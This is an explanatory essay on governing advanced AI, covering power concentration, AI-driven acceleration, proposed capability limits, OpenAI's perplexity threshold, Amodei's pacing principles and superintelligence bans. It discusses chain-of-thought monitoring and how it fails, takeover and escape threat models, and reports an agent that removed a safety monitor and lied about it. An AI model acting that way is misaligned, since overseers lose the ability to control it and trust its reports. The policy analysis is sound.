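The best objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people could still vote to tax and share the gains from AI. Norway earns a lot of money from oil without needing many citizens to extract it, yet it remains democratic and spends the money largely for the public's benefit, so a state can treat its people well without depending on their labour for all its wealth. But Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians' labour for almost everything else. Many states that became rich from oil before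 they had strong institutions have shared power much less. The comparison suggests that a country should settle who owns the gains from AI, and who can vote to redistribute them, while its workers can still go on strike.

### Would the balance between states hold?

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list five dangers. AGI might produce a weapon that gives its owner a sudden advantage, or it might shift power between states more broadly by changing their economies. It might let non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might themselves act in ways that threaten security. The race between states to build AGI might also cause dangerous instability, whether or not anyone succeeds.

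A simple calculation from MacAskill and Moorhouse shows why a small lead might matter more than usual. If two economies both grow as eᵗ and one is a year ahead, it stays about 2.7 times as large for ever. If growth itself keeps speeding up, so that both follow e raised to the power t², the leader's advantage after t years is

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1).

That is about 20-fold after one year and about 150-fold after two. The formula is only a toy model, and no economy has ever grown that fast. But a government that believed it might attack a rival while the two were still evenly matched.

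The main reason for doubt is that nuclear weapons might still protect the weaker side, however large its rival's economy became, but leaders would have to trust that protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an effective missile defence. A state that had one could attack without fear of retaliation, so a rival that expected to face one might strike before the defence was ready. Governments would therefore have to deal with the risk that fear of a future technology can start a war, even if the technology never works.

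### What happens if change comes too fast?

Every institution discussed so far takes time to notice a problem and respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that the total thinking AI does is growing more than 500 times as fast. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort as long as AI contributes little. Suppose that people supply 100 units of research effort, growing by 4 per cent a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing tenfold each year. The total rises from 101 to 114 in the first year, to 208 in the second and to more than 1,100 in the third.

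To show what that might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

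More research effort does not bring a proportional increase in discoveries, and an intelligence explosion may never happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that mathematics and computer science would speed up far more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. But uneven acceleration is awkward for governments, because elections, hearings and court cases would not speed up. A legislature might face ten years' worth of new cyberattack methods between two elections.

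One reply is that people should solve alignment first and then let aligned superintelligence deal with everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree for some subjects, such as advanced nanotechnology, where early work would probably achieve little, but they think other decisions cannot wait.

| Decision | Why it cannot wait |
|---|---|
| How to stop a small group seizing power | The group could act with weaker AI first, and would then control the stronger systems |
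| A promise between the United States and China to share the benefits of AI and respect each other's sovereignty | Once one side has won, it has no reason to promise anything |
| Rules for autonomous weapons and for resources in space | States are setting them now, and the last major space treaty has lasted almost 60 years |
| New institutions, and the choice and training of leaders | Negotiations, terms of office and learning take people years, however good their advice |
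| How AI advisers should behave and who may use them | Officials need access and experience before a crisis, and early standards may last |

The argument behind the second row is that most people would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's wealth to a one-in-five chance of all of it, so rivals who do not know which of them will win should be willing to agree to share. The agreement would work only if each side could trust the winner to keep it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such a promise is very hard to make credible. The third row is also a reason for caution, because if a space treaty signed in 2027 lasts for 60 years, so will any mistakes in it. Early action is safest where a rule is easy to revise, or where nearly everyone can already agree on it, as with a ban on one person taking over the government.

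### Which concerns survive without superintelligence?

In *AI Governance*, an essay published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the political scientist Allan Dafoe compares three ways of thinking about advanced AI. In the first, one or a few superintelligent agents far surpass everyone else. In the second, many different AI systems, including agents, services and largely automated companies, form an ecology with none in charge. In the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes almost every industry but has no aims. Dafoe says superintelligence would be enough to put humanity's survival at risk, but that the risk could also arise without it.

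The second view is easy to overlook because it describes harm that nobody intends. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs helped push US share prices down several per cent within minutes, before prices recovered most of the loss. None of the programs was intelligent in any significant sense, and each did roughly what its owner wanted. People could have switched off any one of them, but nobody controlled the market as a whole.

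Most of the concerns above survive in some form if superintelligence never comes.

| Concern | With many AI systems and none in charge | With AI as a general-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People can correct each system, but perhaps not the whole | Mostly accidents and misuse |
| Legitimacy | Serious if officials cannot check the advice they follow | Limited to secret or badly explained tools, such as COMPAS |
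| Seizure of power | Serious, though rival systems might help to resist | Smaller, but surveillance and automated weapons still help a dictator |
| Work | Serious, because competition drives people out | Depends on how many jobs people keep |
| Military balance | Serious | Serious, as with earlier technologies |
| Speed | Serious if the systems automate research | Much weaker |

Unlike the case for rules against abuse of power and for care with military AI, the case for limiting AI's intelligence depends on a forecast of how intelligent AI will become. A government that expected AI to be like electricity would look instead at how companies and armies used it.

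### Should people hand decisions to AI?

In November 2026 the heads of the leading companies argued in public about whether AI should eventually take decisions out of human hands. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should be content with a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, the statistician who re-analysed METR's time horizons, complaining that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so.

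Three days later the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic believed humanity should one day surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint from Axios, covers Amodei's reply the same day. He rejected the idea and accused Axios of confusing AI that governs with AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes software from start to finish. He opposes giving AI the power to govern, but thinks letting it do these other tasks is often clearly desirable and would save many lives. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

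The Straits Times presents this alongside his earlier remarks. In February 2026 he said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives are at stake, which fits the distinction he now draws. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders who ordered humans around. That sounds much more like government, but he was predicting it, not recommending it.

Amodei's distinction is sensible but may be hard to maintain. Rost describes how an AI with a narrow job could end up governing. If it did well, legislators might vote to give it another job, then another. In an emergency it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because it had worked. The boundaries between jobs are also vague. An AI that sets hospital waiting lists soon starts making recommendations on the health budget, and then on taxes. Each step could be lawful and popular, even though nobody had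 ever voted to let the AI govern.

OpenAI's leaders propose limiting how capable AI becomes, as well as what it is used for. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as saying that even perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This goes further than the argument from unintended goals because it applies even if an AI's goals match people's exactly. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman wants companies to guard against both accidental and deliberate transfers of control, and to take competitive pressure into account. NDTV Profit (2026) adds that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. But Altman calls the limit a high-level idea, and OpenAI has not said how far AI could surpass people before exceeding it.

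In *AI #196*, the blogger thezvi doubts that Anthropic intends a handover, because he thinks it has no plan. Amodei has given one example of a decision he would withhold for now. He does not expect that Claude could safely build successive frontier models entirely on its own, and he says that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement. In its stock market filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. Amodei has not said how much more of the work Claude could take over before people would have to stop it.

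## How has the prospect changed what governments and developers do?

Most AI law deals with harms that AI can cause without being very intelligent. New York City, for example, has required employers since 2023 to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, covered particular uses of AI, such as scoring job applicants, and placed no duties on general-purpose models.

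The prospect of human-level AI has more clearly influenced rules that apply to a model because of its general ability, regardless of its use, and rules about losing control of a system. Governments have adopted a few such rules, mostly on testing and disclosure. In autumn 2026, the leading companies and some of their critics proposed much stronger measures that would limit AI capabilities.

### From a one-sentence warning to law

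In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no specific measures, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it. That November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". The declaration was not binding, but Britain set up a government institute to test frontier models, and several other countries followed.

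EU legislators added duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act during negotiations, and these have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", a category based on abilities that equal or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because the comparison is with other AI, nobody has to decide what counts as human level. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which includes assessing the risk of loss of control as well as the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model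 from the market.

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size, and the law does not let California stop a company from training or releasing a model. New York's RAISE Act,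 which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

A legislator could support any of these laws without believing in superintelligence. The disclosure rules work only if companies disclose something useful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a different one as its own policy. He doubts that a company would find it hard to game a required risk report if it wanted to.

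### What has Washington done?

The defence act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, mentions AGI and told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study which technologies could lead to AGI, how far rival states have got, and what policy the armed forces need for systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Congress thus gave official attention to a prospect that the White House had said in a 2016 report should hardly affect policy. But the committee has no power over companies, and its job includes working out how the armed forces could use such systems.

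The White House has relied on voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

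Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In its statement, the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The US administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the term is weak evidence of what officials expect machines to become. In September Trump planned an "AI Force", according to ExecutiveGov, and in October he appointed the head of what was apparently the same body under the name "Super Intelligence Force". The accord's contents are better evidence, and its controls, auditor and committee are not specific to superintelligence, since a bank could adopt the same ones to guard against fraud. The incident channel is more closely connected with the prospect of AI matching or surpassing human intelligence, since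 a hotline is useful if an AI system does something its owners did not intend and another state mistakes it for an attack.

### Could perplexity set a limit?

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how intelligent models are becoming and agreeing on a point where developers would stop. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes a language model as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it records only what it could not predict. Predicting difficult text requires learning the patterns behind it, so Pachocki thinks better prediction is the main source of new abilities.

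Pachocki reports log-perplexity (L), the logarithm of the perplexity defined earlier, averaged over the pieces of text. Lower is still better. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. The table gives his figures, some of them from The Vanguard USA (2026). The typical probability is e^(−L), assuming L uses natural logarithms.

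| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next piece | What OpenAI saw, or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities |

These small changes in perplexity came with very large changes in what the models could do. Pachocki admits that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. A limit on perplexity would therefore stop developers before they entered a range where they expect to be surprised, rather than at a known danger.

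Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. The first is that developers' scores are hard to compare because they use different test and training data. Models also divide text differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same total probability, with a negative logarithm of 20. If one divides the passage into 25 pieces and the other into 20, their scores per piece are 0.8 and 1.0, though they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this problem, but not the differences in data.

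He also accepts that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 per cent of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only 13 per cent if it is 0.3. Equal reductions in log-perplexity may therefore represent very unequal gains in ability.

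The last and most serious weakness is that perplexity measures pretraining and misses abilities that developers add later by teaching models to reason at length. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart and the later model could do far more. A ceiling set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

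Even so, a limit on perplexity would catch a capable model trained with little computation, whereas a limit on computing power allows more capable models every year as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for many schemes to slow development. Perplexity seems good enough to serve as one warning sign, especially if every developer publishes its scores, but it would be unsafe as the only limit.

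### What would OpenAI limit?

Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor models better. His example of such an improvement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The current method fails if a model reasons without writing its thoughts down, or writes down misleading ones. He expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, perhaps faster than monitoring improves.

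On 30 November Altman and Brockman turned this into two principles: limits on how far AI may exceed people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before each capability threshold. OpenAI would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and it wants the first threshold to test whether people can still monitor the models. That test addresses an existing problem. According to The Vanguard USA, the company disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

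The proposed measure does not suit the first principle well. A limit "relative to people" needs a human score, and perplexity does not provide a useful one. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next piece of text than even fairly small language models. By this measure, machines surpassed people years ago, when they could do very little else that people can.

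OpenAI also has not said who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules, as Constantin notes. Until it does, a rival could agree to the principles without changing its behavior. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) criticizes Pachocki's milestone on similar grounds.

### Amodei's speed limit

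Amodei published his second essay on pacing the same day, with five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in some detail, and they would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
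3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at large banks.
4. A model with greatly improved capabilities could not help build more capable frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

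The first two principles would make regulation apply earlier. A law that applies only at release is too late if the model can break out of a company's computers during testing, or spends months improving its successor before any customer sees it. The fifth principle is close to OpenAI's second, but Amodei would have an agency set the thresholds instead of leaving developers to agree on them. He has not proposed what the thresholds should be.

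The fourth principle is his speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Its effect depends on how much a new model helps. Suppose it makes research s times as fast as the previous model did, and the wait lasts w days. During the wait, researchers using the old model get through as much work as they could have done in w/s days with the new one. The time lost is

w(1 − 1/s).

A 90-day wait delays progress by 30 days if s is 1.5 and by 81 days if s is 10. The wait therefore has little effect while AI gives only modest help and a large effect when AI could otherwise cause an intelligence explosion, which supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait also allows at most about four generations a year, but it doesn't limit how much more capable each generation may be.

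Its definition also has a gap, because research that makes a model better at following instructions improves safety but also makes the model more useful for everything else. A company might classify a lot of capability research as safety work, so evaluators would have to inspect what the model was doing.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposals would let companies get "dangerously close to the line" and would not prevent a dramatic acceleration. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a more basic objection, also reported by Common Dreams, that nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in future, so a regulator judging models one by one may approve dangerous ones. If they are right, Amodei's tests could make matters worse by reassuring people. But ordinary testing finds some dangers, and not knowing what models might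 do would also make it hard to decide when to end a pause.

### What has Anthropic done without a law?

Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. Amodei says no incident caused the delay. The company has continued small-scale research in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

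Anthropic is also trying out its own waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to impose. Using the figures above, a 14-day wait sets progress back by less than five days if s is 1.5, and would still allow about 26 generations a year.

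The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Amodei's offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six of the proposed legal waits would total 12 to 18 months, which might be long enough for a legislature to react. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, so the strongest complaint is that he has not promised any further steps.

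Other changes may have more effect in the short run. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders of capability research. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, though it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

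Outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz says AI companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic can also reverse any of these measures. Amodei thinks self-regulation is insufficient, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. The bills Anthropic supports will be the first test of his commitment to a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed so far would override some state AI laws and restrict the government's power to block models.

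### Should governments ban superintelligence?

Many people want to prohibit the development of superintelligence rather than slow it down. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Hinton, Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed it. Requiring public support would let the public veto even a system that satisfied every engineer, which neither OpenAI nor Amodei offers.

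Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and several co-authors had already proposed in *A Narrow Path* (2024) to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries build institutions that could manage it. Because nobody can be sure which training run would produce superintelligence, their plan would prohibit systems that might lead to it, such as AI systems that improve AI systems or can break out of the computers that hold them. The plan would bar a company from letting Claude help build its successor, which Amodei's rule would allow after 90 days.

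Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and immediately pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it. Some employees of the leading companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

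Accounts of what the bill would ban differ. The sponsors' statement, printed in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary that covers systems that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second definition includes human-level AI, and a prosecutor might argue that GPT-6 Astra already meets it. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so a company might have to delete its main product if the law covers AI that only matches people.

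The Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump could veto it, and many Democrats may prefer something closer to Amodei's proposals.

### Would limits help incumbents or China?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that a few officials would gain the power to stop an entire industry, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping them honest. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he adds that only companies with large legal teams can cope with such rules, so today's leading companies would write them and keep everyone else out.

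The concern about officials is fair, though drug regulators already have similar power over their industry, and courts and legislatures limit how they use it. The argument about incumbents applies better to audits and risk reports than to a shared ceiling on capability. Audits and reports cost a new competitor nearly as much as an established one, and could discourage it from trying to reach the frontier. A ceiling stops the leader first and lets everyone else catch up, although nobody could then overtake the leader by building a more capable model. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies protects a firm like Argil unless it starts training its own frontier models.

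Opponents also argue that American limits would let China take the lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers do not slow down, a single six-week delay uses up about a quarter of a six-month lead. With 90-day waits, the whole six months would be gone after six generations if s were 1.5, and after little more than two if s were 10. The waiting period therefore shrinks the American lead fastest under the same conditions in which it does most to prevent an explosion.

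Amodei proposes slowing China too, through stricter controls on chip exports and limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. Sanders and Casar would add international agreements. Either approach might work, but neither is certain to, and a country that adopts long waiting periods without either is relying on its lead being larger than it appears. Domestic competition also makes restraint difficult. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run.

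### How do the measures compare?

| Measure | What triggers it | Who would enforce it | Does it bind? | What it assumes about how near superintelligence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | European Commission | Yes | Nothing; it covers today's best models |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large companies | State attorney general | Yes, mostly through disclosure | Nothing |
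| White House Accord | A company's signature | Company boards and outside auditors | No | Nothing, despite its name |
| OpenAI's limits | Perplexity and other tests, at values not yet set | Nobody named | Only if developers agree | Near enough to need a first limit soon |
| Amodei's waiting period | A large gain in a frontier model's capability | A qualified agency | Only if Congress passes it | AI may soon be able to build its successors |
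| Amodei's safety thresholds | Capability that outruns safeguards | A qualified agency | Only if Congress passes them | Dangerous abilities are near, but developers can make them safe |
| Anthropic's 14-day trial | Any new model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | No | As for Amodei's waiting period |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human-level or superhuman ability, depending on the definition; the pause starts at once | A new federal department | Only if it becomes law | Near enough to justify an immediate pause; the ban itself would suit any date |
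| Statement on Superintelligence | Any attempt to build superintelligence | Governments, in a way not specified | No | Companies might build it within about ten years |
| *A Narrow Path* | Abilities that could lead to superintelligence | National regulators and an international body | Only if states adopt it | It could arrive well before people are ready, which may take 20 years |

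## Are these concerns premature?

People who call these concerns premature may mean that superhuman AI is too far off to bother with, that nobody understands it well enough to write sensible rules, or that it will change society slowly enough for people to adapt as they go. These are separate views, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### Is it too far off?

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might crowd and pollute Mars in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. The panel for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) was nearly as relaxed in its first report, in September 2016. It found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent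 threat to humankind, and thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future.

Ng was claiming both that the problem was distant and that early work on it would be wasted. Stuart Russell answered the second claim in *Human Compatible*, where he wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Russell's comparison fits the present better than Ng's because several of the world's richest companies now say they are trying to build superhuman AI.

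Sceptics today rarely claim that AGI is centuries away. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argued only that AGI was unlikely in the near term and that politicians who planned around it were believing a sales pitch. He relied on the survey in which most AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. That survey came before the mathematical results of 2026. RAND, in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, considers it plausible that AI will match people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

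Whether a date is "far off" depends on how long preparation takes. The European Union took more than four years to go from the first draft of its AI Act to duties for general-purpose models, even though it already had a parliament, courts and regulators. Treaties can take much longer. Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva worked on a ban on chemical weapons from 1980 to 1992, and the ban came into force in 1997. If work on an AI treaty started now and took as long, the treaty would come into force in about 2043.

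Some treaties are agreed faster. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible only two years later. That speed depended on work that began long before the hole was discovered. Chemists had warned about the chemicals since 1974, and states had already signed a framework agreement on protecting the ozone layer.

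*Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, accepts that nobody knows whether artificial general intelligence is possible or how to define it, but argues that policymakers should take precautions anyway. That is right, but it leaves open which precautions to take, and some are much easier to justify under uncertainty than others.

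### Is it too vague to regulate?

The AI100 panel also thought that regulating "AI" in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly between fields. AGI is even harder to define. Salvaggio describes a conversation in which the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, went through half a dozen descriptions of it. The first was a system that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer. The last was systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which Salvaggio points out would include an automatic telephone switchboard.

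A law based only on the scale of training can be precise, because training computation is easy to count, but it will miss some improvements in AI. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that many recent gains have come from later training and from giving models more computation when they answer.

Some early rules for digital technology aimed at the wrong thing. In the 1990s the US government worried that encryption software would let criminals communicate in secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, recounts how officials restricted exports of the software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled the restrictions back. Encryption now protects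 online banking and shopping, so the rules would have done a lot of damage if they had lasted.

The technology scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easy to change when it is new, but people cannot yet foresee which changes they will want. By the time they can see the harm, firms, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a Royal Commission in early twentieth-century Britain, which thought the worst problem with the motor car was the dust it raised from untarred roads. The commission could not have foreseen suburbs that nobody can live in without a car, which are now very hard to redesign.

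The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, calls a related problem the evidence dilemma. As Xavier summarises it, acting too early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge was mainly concerned with losing the power to change course. The evidence dilemma can arise even if governments keep that power, because the harm may happen while they are still collecting evidence.

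Neither dilemma shows that governments should act early or that they should wait. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. The charge of vagueness is much stronger against some measures than others. A ban on superintelligence can work only if superintelligence is well defined, but a duty to report incidents in which an AI agent breaks into computers does not require anyone to define intelligence. Hiring people who know how to test models doesn't require a definition either, and the AI100 panel itself recommended building technical expertise at all levels of government.

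Waiting may not produce a clearer definition of AGI. Researchers have disagreed about what counts as human-level intelligence since Turing's day, and AGI systems may arrive before legislators have an agreed definition to work from.

According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, the case against AGI laws does not extend to laws about existing harms, such as deepfakes, or harms from the more powerful systems expected soon. Someone who considers AGI laws premature can therefore still support a lot of AI regulation.

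### Will it come slowly enough to adapt?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that society will have time to adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, and think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Their analysis excludes military AI.

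Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into four processes:

- Invention produces new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation turns the methods into products that people can use.
- Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider spread of a technology, which may require firms, customs and laws to change.

Inventing a method, building a good product with it, and spreading that product through an industry each have their own speed limits, so a sudden advance in the first need not cause a sudden change in the economy. Suppose these stages take two, three, and 15 years respectively. If AI cut the first stage to nothing, the whole process would still take 18 years instead of 20.

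Their main historical example is electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, the gains still hardly showed in productivity figures. Putting electric motors into old factories did not help much. Owners had to redesign the buildings around production lines, and then change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

AI spreads even more slowly in safety-critical work. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child abuse. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complicated models can fail in ways that testers miss. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs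 was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

They also warn that counting users exaggerates adoption. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study behind these figures estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that it saved about a quarter of the time in those hours. The figures are more than two years old, but in November 2026 leevinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still told a meeting of historians that people were adopting the technology in an entirely ordinary way.

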